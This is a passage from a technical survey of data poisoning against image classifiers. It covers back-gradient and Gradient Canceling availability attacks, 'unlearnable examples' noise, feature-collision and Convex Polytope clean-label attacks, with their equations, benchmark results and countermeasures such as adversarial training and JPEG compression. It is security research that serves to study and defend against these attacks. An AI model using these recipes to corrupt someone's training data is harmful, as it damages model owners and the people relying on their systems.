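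where $\eta$ is the step size, and applied the chain rule from the last step back to the first. This shows how the final parameters depend on a poison even if training stopped early. Storing the parameters at every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers them by running the steps backwards, adding what each one had subtracted.

The method worked well on small linear problems. With 1,000 training images of all ten MNIST digits, adding up to 60 poisons (6% of the clean set) almost doubled the error of logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network, the standard type for images, with more than 450,000 parameters, using only three digits and adding 10 poisons to 1,000 images. The network's error barely rose, while the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions. The researchers described the test as a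 proof of concept, and 1% is a small share of poisons, but the comparison between the two models is fair.

Later tests on full datasets confirmed the difference. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* ran the back-gradient attack on 42,000 MNIST images, with poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean set. The attack took 2,153 hours, or about three months, and lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Flipping labels lowered accuracy by 0.01 points and needed no computation.

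Their own attack makes all the poisons at once. The attacker trains a second network that takes clean images with their labels and returns altered images, which keep their original labels. For each step this network takes, a simulated victim takes 20 training steps. The attacker still needs the inverse of $H$, the huge matrix of second derivatives, but only its product with one vector. Conjugate gradients, a standard method, approximates that product without constructing the matrix.

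This attack took 75 hours on the small MNIST network and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points, from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, with the same 3% budget, it lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 4.29 points and of ResNet-18 by 5.54 points. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective only if it adds more error, in percentage points, than the budget, so this one was effective on CIFAR-10 but not on the MNIST network. The results also don't support a simple rule that larger networks are safer, since ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the much smaller network on the same images.

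*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025), a thesis that combines this work with later studies, concludes that neural networks resist such attacks much better than linear models. It also reports that models built on a pre-trained feature extractor become significantly more vulnerable when the new task is very different from the extractor's training data.

### Editing the weights directly

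Weak results may mean that the attacks are poor or that the goal is unachievable. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) tried to find out which by testing what an attacker could do by changing the trained weights directly. They changed the weights of the small MNIST network by up to 50% of their overall size, in a direction chosen to do harm, and its accuracy fell by 24.78 points. Poisoning with the 2022 attack had changed the weights more, by 74%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Much more harmful weights therefore exist close to the original ones, but training on the poisoned data had not reached them.

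Lu and colleagues then asked how much poison it would take to make training end at a particular set of bad weights $w$. Training comes to rest where the total gradient is zero, so at $w$ the poisons have to cancel the pull of the clean data:

$$g_{clean}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{poison}(w) = 0$$

Each $g$ is an average gradient of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning budget as a share of the clean set. This condition has one component per weight. Taking the inner product of both sides with the desired weights $w$ keeps only the gradients' components along $w$, which is enough to give a limit.

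For logistic regression, let $t = y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive when $w$ classifies the example correctly. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, and the example contributes

$$w \cdot \nabla \ell = \frac{-t}{1 + e^{t}}.$$

This is the rate at which the loss rises when all the weights grow by the same factor. For an example that $w$ gets wrong, the rate is positive and has no upper limit, because larger weights make the model more confident in its mistake. So if $w$ fits the clean data badly enough, the clean average, $c$, is positive, and the poisons' contribution must be negative.

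Only examples that $w$ classifies correctly can do that, and they pull weakly. If $w$ is very sure of an example, the loss is already close to zero and hardly changes. The lowest possible value is about $-0.28$, at $t \approx 1.28$, where the model gives the label a probability of 78%. No poison can exceed this pull, whatever it looks like, so

$$c - 0.28\,\varepsilon \le 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{c}{0.28}.$$

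If $c$ is 0.0139, the threshold is 5% of the clean set. With only 4%, no set of poisons can make training end at these weights. Lu and colleagues proved that suitable poisons exist above the threshold, provided that the attacker may place them anywhere.

*Least squares*, the usual method for predicting quantities such as prices, has no such threshold. Its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, and with $t = w \cdot x$ an example contributes $t(t - y)$. If an attacker sets $t = 1$ and $y = 1{,}000$, each bad example contributes $-999$, so a budget of about 0.0014% cancels the same 0.0139. This works only if the attacker can choose extreme values of $y$. If $y$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$, the lowest possible contribution is $-0.25$, and there is a threshold again.

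### What the threshold leaves open

The threshold applies to one exact set of weights, and other weights may be just as harmful and reachable with fewer bad examples. Suppose a logistic regression has a single weight $w$ and no constant, and every clean example has $yx = 1$. Any negative $w$ then misclassifies them all. For $w = -1$, $c$ is 0.73 and the threshold is 262% of the clean set. For $w = -0.0274$, $c$ is 0.0139 and the threshold is 5%, although the model makes the same mistakes, with less confidence.

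The attack with the smaller budget needs more distant poisons. To reach $t = 1.28$ with such a small weight, a poison must lie about 47 units from zero, compared with 1.28 units when $w = -1$. If the poisons must stay within a distance $R$ of zero, the weight turns negative only when the budget exceeds $1/R$, which is 2% of the clean set for $R = 50$ and 50% for $R = 2$. As with the two averages, a tiny budget is dangerous if the victim accepts extreme values.

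The same argument applies to the last layer of a neural network, but it gives only a necessary condition, because the poisons must also cancel the gradients in all the other layers. With ten classes, the limit on the pull is about 1.1 instead of 0.28. Lu and colleagues still used the two-class value for their networks because it predicted their results better. Using that value, they would need an estimated poison set 98% the size of the clean set to reproduce the directly edited MNIST network, which is about four times the proven minimum.

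Their attack, *Gradient Canceling*, uses the edited weights as its target and adjusts the poisons until the two average gradients nearly cancel at that point. The weights stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain while making the poisons. The victim then trains from scratch on the clean data and the poisons. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points, with poison budgets given as shares of the clean set.

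| Attack | Logistic regression, MNIST | Small convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 attack, 3% | 2.79 | 1.11 | 5.54 |
| Gradient Canceling, 3% | 22.97 | 9.55 | 13.73 |
| Gradient Canceling, 10% | 63.83 | 20.10 | 16.40 |
| Gradient Canceling, 100% | 67.01 | 23.80 | 18.33 |
| Weights edited directly | 70.87 | 24.78 | 21.69 |

Much of the earlier weakness was therefore a weakness of the attacks. A budget of 3% is far below any of the thresholds, yet it now does several times the damage, because training can move a long way towards bad weights without reaching them. The threshold is not a cap on lost accuracy. (Researchers on defence have derived guarantees of that kind by other means.)

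However, the poisons behind these figures could have pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to the range of the clean data, the accuracy drop at 3% poison shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the small network and by about half for logistic regression. The attacker also knew the clean training data and the network's architecture.

### Random accuracy from 1% of poisons

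A result in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025, first released in 2024) seems to contradict all this. Poisons that made up only 1% of the data in each training step reduced a neural network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

Bouaziz and colleagues started from an attack on distributed training, where many participants compute gradients on their own data and send only the gradients. A malicious participant can send any numbers, which researchers already knew could wreck a model. The team asked whether images could do the same. At each training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient and then searches for images and labels that would produce a similar one. Privacy researchers had developed this kind of search, called *gradient inversion*, to reconstruct people's private images from the gradients they share.

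The attack targeted a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the most effective version, the harmful gradient was the average clean gradient shifted by a multiple of its natural variation. When poisons made up 1% of each batch, three of four training runs diverged.

Unlike an ordinary poisoner, the attacker in this experiment sees the network's current weights at every training step and makes new poisons to suit them. An ordinary poisoner contributes one fixed set of examples, which training reuses on every pass. Here, new poisons make up 1% of each batch, so the planned 50 passes through the data would use about half as many different poisons as there are clean images.

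An attacker who can intervene at every training step also has an easier task, because they only have to keep pushing the parameters until training diverges. A fixed set of poisons has to make training converge to bad weights, so the gradient from the poisons must cancel the gradient from the clean data at those weights. The threshold follows from that condition, so it doesn't apply to a run that never converges.

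The attack's effect also depends on the victim's optimizer. The runs diverged under plain gradient descent, which moves the parameters in proportion to the average gradient. A few enormous gradients can distort that average, much as the poisons at 300 distorted the class mean. Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales the gradients before each step. With Adam, the same attack at 1% lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. At 20%, the best accuracy was still 62.1%, although training took 22 passes instead of 4 to reach its best point.

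Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the attack was weaker when each poison had to stay close to a real image, and that stopping training early reduced the damage. They did not test the same attack with a single fixed set of poisons, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect comes from intervening at every step. But they note that availability attacks perform poorly under the usual rules, and they call their own assumptions impractical for now.

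## Lowering accuracy by slightly changing every training example

An attacker who can slightly change every training example can do far more harm to a neural network than one who can only add a small share of examples, and people do not notice the changes. The poisoning budget is 100% of the training set, but the labels stay correct and the number of images stays the same.

In most experiments, the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by at most 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered within this limit. The network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images, but only 6.25% of the test images and 6.16% of the original versions of the training images. This case best fits the definition of classical poisoning in *Backdoor Learning*.

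*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave such data its name. The method was meant to let people alter their photographs before posting them, so that companies could not train face recognition systems on them without permission. The "attacker" is then the owner of the data, and the "victim" is whoever trains on it without permission.

### A pattern that disappears at test time

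A small invented example shows the mechanism. A training set has 100 pictures of dogs and 100 of frogs. Ears are visible in 90 of the dog pictures, and something like ears in 10 of the frog pictures. The attacker puts a faint mark on every dog picture and on no frog picture. Let $r$ be $+1$ if ears are visible and $-1$ if not, and let $m$ be $+1$ with the mark and $-1$ without it. Logistic regression then computes the score

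$$w_m m + w_r r$$

and answers "dog" if it is positive.

Both weights start at zero. The first training step, with step size 1, raises the weight of the mark to 0.5, because the mark always matches the label. It raises the weight of the ears to only 0.4, because ears match the label 90% of the time. Test pictures have no marks, so a picture of a dog with ears gets a score of $-0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$, and the model classifies it as a frog. After this single step, the model classifies every test picture as a frog, so its accuracy is 50%, compared with the 90% it would have reached without the marks.

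Further training does not help, because the weight of the mark keeps growing while the weight of the ears levels off at about 1.1, half of what it would reach if the model were trained on unmarked pictures. The model has learned that ears are informative, but the mark has more influence on its predictions.

In real images the mark is a pattern of tiny changes spread over all the pixels. Suppose it randomly raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values by 8/255. A detector that multiplies each value by the sign of the pattern's change there and adds up the results gets $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$ from the pattern. If the values in a photograph typically lie about 0.25 from their average, the photograph contributes only about $0.25 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 14$ in either direction. A classifier can therefore very easily detect a pattern that people overlook.

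### Two opposite recipes

Huang and colleagues chose the noise $\delta_i$ for each image so as to make the training loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The attacker trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the network's loss on the images, and repeats both until the network makes almost no errors. Training and adjusting the noise both minimise the same loss, whereas the attacker's and victim's objectives usually conflict. The idea was that an example with almost no loss barely changes the parameters, so a network would learn nothing more from it.

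Adding separate noise to each training image lowered a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%. Adding one shared pattern per class lowered it from 94.95% to 16.42%. The noise also worked on networks other than the one used to make it, though VGG-11, an older design, still reached 29% accuracy with per-image noise. Shared patterns take less computation to make but are easier to expose, since averaging the images of a class can reveal them.

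Fowl and colleagues instead maximised the loss. Using a fixed network already trained on clean data, they turned every training image into an adversarial example for that network and left the labels unchanged. This method produced the 6.25% above and needs only one trained network. Huang and colleagues had also tried adversarial noise, but found that it had little effect when each image had its own noise. They had used 20 optimisation steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250.

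Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a network at 6.25% must have learned something real about the images and attached it to the wrong labels. If the attacker alters a dog picture until the fixed network classifies it as a cat, the picture contains faint features that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on it under the label "dog" learns that those features mean "dog", and later misclassifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of errors when they altered all images of each class so that the fixed network would classify them as one other class. When they trained a network on the same altered images but with the labels the fixed network gave them, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

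Pushing each class towards a chosen wrong one made the most difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Ordinary adversarial noise reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that ordinary noise pushes images into relatively few classes, so the noise is less useful for telling the labels apart.

### How far the shortcut explanation goes

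Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, proposed that minimising and maximising the loss have the same effect because both kinds of noise give the network a *shortcut*, a simple feature that predicts the label in training but is useless afterwards. They subtracted the clean images from the altered ones and trained a linear classifier on the noise alone. It fitted 100% of the loss-minimising noise and 91.5% of the ordinary adversarial noise, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

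This alone could be a side effect, so they also made deliberately simple noise. They drew random clusters of points, one per class, and stretched each number into a small square patch of pixels. The program used neither the photographs nor a neural network and took less than three seconds, while the two optimised recipes took about an hour each. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy. An easily separated pattern is therefore enough to ruin training, at least if it survives the random cropping and flipping that training normally includes, which this noise did not do without the patches.

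Removing the pattern should then restore accuracy, and it does when all images in a class share the same pattern. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the altered images and removed the ten directions it relied on from every image. Accuracy with Huang and colleagues' class patterns rose from 14.49% to 89.98%, about the same as for clean images treated the same way. For adversarial noise, it rose only from 7.96% to 14.74%.

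The same team found an exception to linear separability. *Autoregressive* noise, in which a formula computes each pixel value from its neighbours, is harder for a linear classifier to fit than clean images (39.58% against 53.88%), yet it lowers test accuracy to 13.77%. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate this noise, so the shortcut has to be simple for the victim's kind of network but doesn't have to be linear.

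Speed of learning gives mixed support to the idea that networks learn the noise first and nothing else. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 25 kinds of altered data and noted when the training loss first fell below 0.5. The sooner this happened, the lower the peak test accuracy tended to be. But with their version of the adversarial recipe, test accuracy reached 57.3% during training before ending at 8.15%. A victim who checks accuracy on clean images during training and stops after eight passes through the data would keep much of that 57.3%. In this case, the network learned useful features early, and its predictions went wrong later.

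Some of those features remain at the end of training. The 2023 study froze the feature extractors of poisoned networks and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. With the best extractor from the adversarial recipe, test accuracy reached 69.99%, against 35.97% for an extractor with random parameters. With loss-minimising noise, it reached only 39.56%. So a network can have low test accuracy and still have learned something from the data, which matters to an owner who wants to keep that information private.

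*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. Linear classifiers should be the easiest to mislead with a linear shortcut, but they still reach over 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on such data, while deep networks can fall to 10%. Adversarial noise made with a ResNet-18 hardly affects a plain two-layer network, which reaches 55.78%, compared with 56.15% on clean data.

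Zhu and colleagues suggest looking at *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They estimated how much the features of an altered image reveal about the features of its clean original. Across the methods they compared, larger drops in mutual information mostly went with larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). One exception is that autoregressive noise lowers mutual information more than adversarial noise does, but lowers accuracy less. Adding a term that lowers mutual information to the loss-minimising recipe reduced accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%, which is better evidence than the correlation. Their own method, which makes the features of altered images in the same class as similar as possible, reduced it to 9.95%.

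The mutual information and shortcut explanations seem compatible. A network that relies on a pattern shared by a class will give all images of that class similar features, which will then contain little information about what each image shows. Relying on this shortcut is one way the damage can arise, and mutual information describes that damage more generally.

### When some of the images stay clean

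The effect on overall accuracy almost disappears once part of the training set is clean. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 19.93% when they altered all of them. Clean images lack the added pattern, so the network can fit them only by learning what dogs and frogs look like.

For a data owner, the more useful comparison is with training on the clean images alone. Training on only the clean fifth gave 84.30%, so the other 40,000 images added only about 2.5 points. Fowl and colleagues found the same with their poisons when half the images were clean. A network trained on the mixture reached 92.20%, and one trained on the clean half alone reached 92.48%. The altered images don't harm the model, but they also contribute very little to it. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that this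 protection also weakens when existing methods cover only part of the data, and offers a new method that preserves more of it.

Yu and Sakuma did more harm by steering the victim's model towards a deliberately bad one. Accuracy fell to 60.2% when they altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 images, and to 72.0% when they altered 40%. Both results required changes of up to 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. At the usual limit, altering 80% of the images left accuracy at 90.9%.

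Altering every image of one class works much better. When Yu and colleagues applied loss-minimising noise to a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. The network learned to recognise the class by the noise pattern, so it misclassifies clean images of that class, which lack the pattern.

This helps someone who can alter only their own photographs. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset by altering their photographs. The trained network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the figure for protected people to 8%.

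But many face recognition systems compare the features of two photographs to decide whether both show the same person, rather than matching a face to a fixed list of people. Huang and colleagues also tested this kind of system. It still worked well on the 50 protected people, though somewhat less well than on others, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525 people. To make the comparison nearly useless, they had to alter the whole dataset, which no individual can do.

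### When the victim learns in another way

The noise is made for a network that starts from random parameters and learns from labels. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) tested it under *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of the same image while keeping the features of different images apart. Usually, only a classifier trained afterwards on these features uses labels.

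With loss-minimising noise, ordinary training reached 18.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while four contrastive methods all reached about 89%. With adversarial noise, ordinary training reached 6.94% and the contrastive methods 75–77%. The absence of labels can't fully explain the gap, because a contrastive method that uses labels also reached 89.04% on the loss-minimising noise. Noise designed for contrastive learning was ineffective against ordinary training, which still reached about 94%. When Liu and colleagues combined both objectives in one noise pattern, the best of the six learning methods they tried reached 41.72%, still about four times the accuracy of guessing.

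Pretraining is a more common obstacle. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and continued training all of its layers on altered CIFAR-10 images. Loss-minimising noise reduced accuracy from 84.10% with clean images to 61.82%, and a method designed to transfer between learning methods reduced it only to 82.72%. With random starting parameters, the same two methods had reduced accuracy to 16.42% and 10.67%, respectively. Accuracy fell gradually as the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

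The ear example suggests why. If the ears' weight starts at 2.2, the value it would have after training on clean pictures, the mark's weight takes 16 steps to exceed it instead of one. A network that already has good features can use them to fit much of the new data before it comes to rely on the noise.

Li, Xu and colleagues designed noise to overcome this. They adjusted each class's pattern until adding it to a picture from another class made a pretrained network assign the picture to the pattern's class. This is a harder test than adding the pattern to a picture of its own class, because the pattern has to override the picture's content. Accuracy with the pretrained ResNet-18 dropped to 14.40%.

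### Countermeasures, and what remains for data owners

A victim who suspects such noise can use *adversarial training*, which replaces each image during training with a slightly changed version, chosen to maximize the network's error. A network trained this way can't rely on patterns smaller than the permitted change. In the 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, adversarial training restored accuracy to 84–87% for most kinds of noise. However, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.37% to 87.16%, and it takes much more computation.

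In response, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that minimises the adversarial training loss. Zhu and colleagues compared this variant with the original and with their own method. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Mixup, a common form of *augmentation* (random alteration of images during training), blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Mixup | JPEG compression, quality 10 | Adversarial training, 2/255 | Adversarial training, 8/255 |
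|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45 | 95.83 | 83.12 | 91.95 | 85.10 |
| Loss-minimising noise | 24.17 | 27.22 | 82.94 | 52.81 | 84.57 |
| Robust variant | 22.94 | 18.74 | 82.20 | 30.64 | 85.99 |
| Zhu and colleagues' noise | 9.95 | 10.78 | 81.93 | 17.39 | 70.56 |

Mixup and two other strong augmentations, which blank out part of an image or paste in part of another, do almost nothing against the noise. The robust variant helps the attacker only when the victim trains against changes much smaller than the noise. The newest noise still lowers the victim's accuracy by about 15 points at 8/255. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result, 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, and describes such a model as largely unusable. Whether it is unusable depends on the application, but a model with that accuracy has still learned a lot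 from the data.

Heavy JPEG compression works against all three kinds of noise in the table. It takes little compute, can be applied without knowing anything about the noise, and brings accuracy to within about one percentage point of training on compressed clean images. That is still about 11 points below ordinary training on clean data. Zhu and colleagues cleaned the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which restored accuracy to between 85% and 89% for every kind of noise they tested it on.

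The noise that Li, Xu and colleagues built against pretrained networks holds up better under compression. Accuracy stayed at or below 20.41% down to quality 30 and rose to 68.08% only at quality 10, which visibly damages the pictures. The protection has therefore improved since 2021, but an owner can't count on it against a victim who is willing to lose some accuracy. As the 2023 study points out, owners also cannot change images that others have already downloaded, so noise chosen today has to withstand every countermeasure developed later.

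## Feature collisions: poisons that share the target's internal representation

An attacker can sometimes get one chosen image misclassified by adding a single altered image to the training set. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, called *feature collision*. The poison looks like an ordinary image of the base class and carries that class's label, but the feature extractor gives it almost the same features as the target image.

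The attacker has to know the victim's feature extractor but needs none of the training data. The method also avoids the computationally demanding two-level problem, because the attacker adjusts one image without retraining the network.

### How the attacker makes the poison

The attacker chooses the target $x_t$ and a *base image* $x_b$, an ordinary picture from the base class, and looks for the image

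$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - x_b\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixels, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that the attacker sets. If $\beta$ were zero, the poison could turn into a copy of the target, and anyone checking the labels would notice. A very large $\beta$ would keep the poison a copy of the base image, with no special effect.

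The attacker starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The first moves the image in the direction that brings its features closer to the target's:

$$\hat{x} = x - \lambda \nabla_x \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2$$

The second pulls the result part of the way back to the base image:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, x_b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

This is a weighted average. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25 and the first step has moved a pixel from 100 to 110, the second step moves it back to 108. In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the distance between the two closest training images.

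Both terms can be small at once because tiny changes in pixels can move an image a long way in feature space. Koh and Liang (2017) measured this effect in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, where they attacked the same kind of network with a different method. Their altered training images moved less than 1% of the average distance between an image and its class centre in pixel space, but about 100% of the corresponding average in feature space.

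### Why the target takes the poison's label

Suppose the victim freezes the feature extractor and trains only a new last layer. If the poison and the target have identical features, any last layer gives them the same scores, so one that labels the poison as the base class also labels the target as the base class.

Usually some distance $r$ remains between the two. Let $s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$ be the base class's lead, meaning its score minus the score of the target's true class. Here $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. Then

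$$|s(x_p) - s(x_t)| = |w \cdot (\phi(x_p) - \phi(x_t))| \le \|w\|\, r.$$

Suppose the base class leads by 2.0 on the poison, the norm $\|w\|$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 3. Its lead on the target can differ from 2.0 by at most $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, so it is at least 0.5, and with two classes the target is classified as the base class. Geometrically, the poison lies $2.0/0.5 = 4$ units inside the base class's region, so a target 3 units away must also be in that region. With more than two classes, the base class needs such a lead over each of the others.

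The inequality describes the worst case, in which the gap between poison and target is perpendicular to the boundary. If most of the gap runs parallel to the boundary, the leads are nearly equal even when $r$ is larger.

The guarantee disappears if the last layer fits the poison only weakly. With a lead of 1.0 on the poison, the lead on the target could be as low as $-0.5$. Clean images near the target also matter, because the same inequality applies to them. If the target is a fish and a correctly labelled fish lies 3 units from it with a lead of $-2.0$, the target's lead is at most $-0.5$. The poison and this fish therefore push the target's lead in opposite directions, and the last layer cannot fit both so well with weights of this size.

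### One poison among 1,801 images

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. For each of 1,099 test images, they made one poison targeting that image and trained a new last layer on the 1,800 clean images plus the poison, which amounted to 0.06% of the clean set.

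The attack succeeded all 1,099 times, and the model's median probability for the wrong class was 99.6%. The clean model was 99.5% accurate, so it presumably misclassified five or six of these images even without poisoning. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. On a test set of this size, 0.2 points is about two images, normally including the target.

The attack also succeeded every time when Shafahi and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 2/255, and it succeeded on all 100 targets they tried after adding cats as a third class. They warn that a 100% success rate is unusual. The last layer in these tests had more weights than there were training examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

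The poison turned the weight vector of the last layer by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data. Yet the model's accuracy hardly changed, probably because the boundary turned in a direction in which the clean images barely vary. If training adds a component at right angles to $w$, a turn of 23 degrees means that this component is 42% as long as $w$. An image with no component in that direction keeps its old score, while the poison and the target, which lie at nearly the same place in feature space, cross the boundary together. Koh and Liang observed the same tendency in their attack, which altered training images along directions of low variance.

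### Influence functions, the earlier attack

An *influence function* estimates how much a small change to one training example would change the loss on one test example. It applies the calculus shortcut described earlier, which uses the inverse of $H$, to the loss on the target. Koh and Liang used it to alter an existing training image. In each of 100 rounds, they moved the image's pixels slightly in the direction that would most raise the target's loss, then retrained the last layer.

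They used the same network and task, again with 1,800 training images, and made a separate poisoned training set for each target. Altering one training image per target flipped the prediction for 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the clean model had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% with this 57%, but the two attackers worked under different limits. Koh and Liang allowed only changes that disappear when each colour value is rounded to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, so an attacker could not deliver them in a normal upload. Shafahi and colleagues used a limit of 2/255, which is tiny but several times looser. The comparison therefore does not establish how much of the difference comes from the method. Collisions have a clearer advantage in practice, because the attacker needs neither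 the training data nor repeated retraining.

Koh and Liang also attacked several targets with one image. They took 30 test photographs of the first author's dog in different poses and altered a single training image to raise the average loss on them. This changed the model's predictions for 16 of the photographs. The training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model classified it with less confidence than any other training image, so it had an unusually strong effect on the weights. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

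### When the victim retrains every layer

If the victim trains all the layers, the distance $r$ between poison and target can grow during training. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a reduced version of AlexNet. They started from weights trained on clean data and continued training with one poison added, a frog image that collided with a target airplane image.

The attack failed because retraining separated the frog from the airplane in feature space. The two had overlapped before retraining. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary had barely moved. The collision had exploited a flaw in how the early layers process images, and training on the correctly labelled frog repaired that flaw. The poison is in effect an adversarial example with a correct label, so by training on it the victim unknowingly performed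 a small amount of adversarial training.

To keep the two together, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target faintly into the poisons. Before optimising a poison, they replaced its base image with

$$0.3\, x_t + 0.7\, x_b,$$

so a pixel of 100 in the base image and 200 in the target becomes 130. They also used 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. That is 0.1% of the clean set. The network would now have to find features that separate the target from 50 images that all contain a faint copy of it.

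About 60% of attacks succeeded with birds as targets and dogs as the base class, and 53% succeeded with airplanes as targets and frogs as the base class. Each rate comes from 30 trials, so chance could easily explain the difference. When the researchers instead targeted the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, 70% of attacks succeeded. Outliers are probably easier to flip because fewer images of their own class lie nearby, but a 17-point gap between such small samples is weak evidence.

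The poisons worked differently here than with a frozen extractor. The boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree, while training moved the target and the poisons together out of the target's own class region and into that of the base class. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed whenever the researchers left out the different base images, the blending or the collision itself.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) state in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that a collision attack fails if the victim updates the feature extractor. This is true for the single poison, but not always for the 50 blended ones. Blending makes the poisons easier to spot. At 30%, some of the frogs visibly contain an airplane, and at 50% the blend is obvious.

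### Convex Polytope: surrounding the target

A collision in one network's feature space may not exist in another's, so an attacker who has to guess the victim's feature extractor often fails. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, also found that collisions can leave visible traces in the poison images. Each poison has to match the target in hundreds or thousands of features, and the easiest way to do that may be to add visible parts of the target to the image. One of their poisons, a picture of a hook meant to collide with a fish, had a fish's tail.

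Their attack, *Convex Polytope*, drops the requirement that any single poison lie near the target. It places several poisons around the target in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

The lead $s$ is a linear function of the features, so the target's lead is the same weighted average of the poisons' leads. If the last layer labels every poison as the base class, all their leads are positive, and so is the average. Suppose two poisons lie 10 units from the target on opposite sides, each with a lead of 2.0, and $\|w\|$ is again 0.5. The target is their midpoint, so its lead is exactly 2.0, whereas the inequality for a single poison guarantees only that it is at least $-3.0$.

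The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the target lies outside the shape the poisons enclose, a flat surface can separate it from all of them. Some last layer could then label every poison as the base class and still classify the target correctly.

Since the attacker does not have the victim's extractor, Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained $m$ surrogate networks $\phi_i$ and minimised

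$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(x_t) - \sum_j c_j^{(i)} \phi_i(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x_t)\|^2}$$

subject to a cap on the change in each pixel. The denominator keeps networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. The algorithm first finds the best weights $c$ for each network, then takes one step to improve the images, clips them to the cap, and repeats. During this process it also applies *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, so that each surrogate acts like many slightly different networks.

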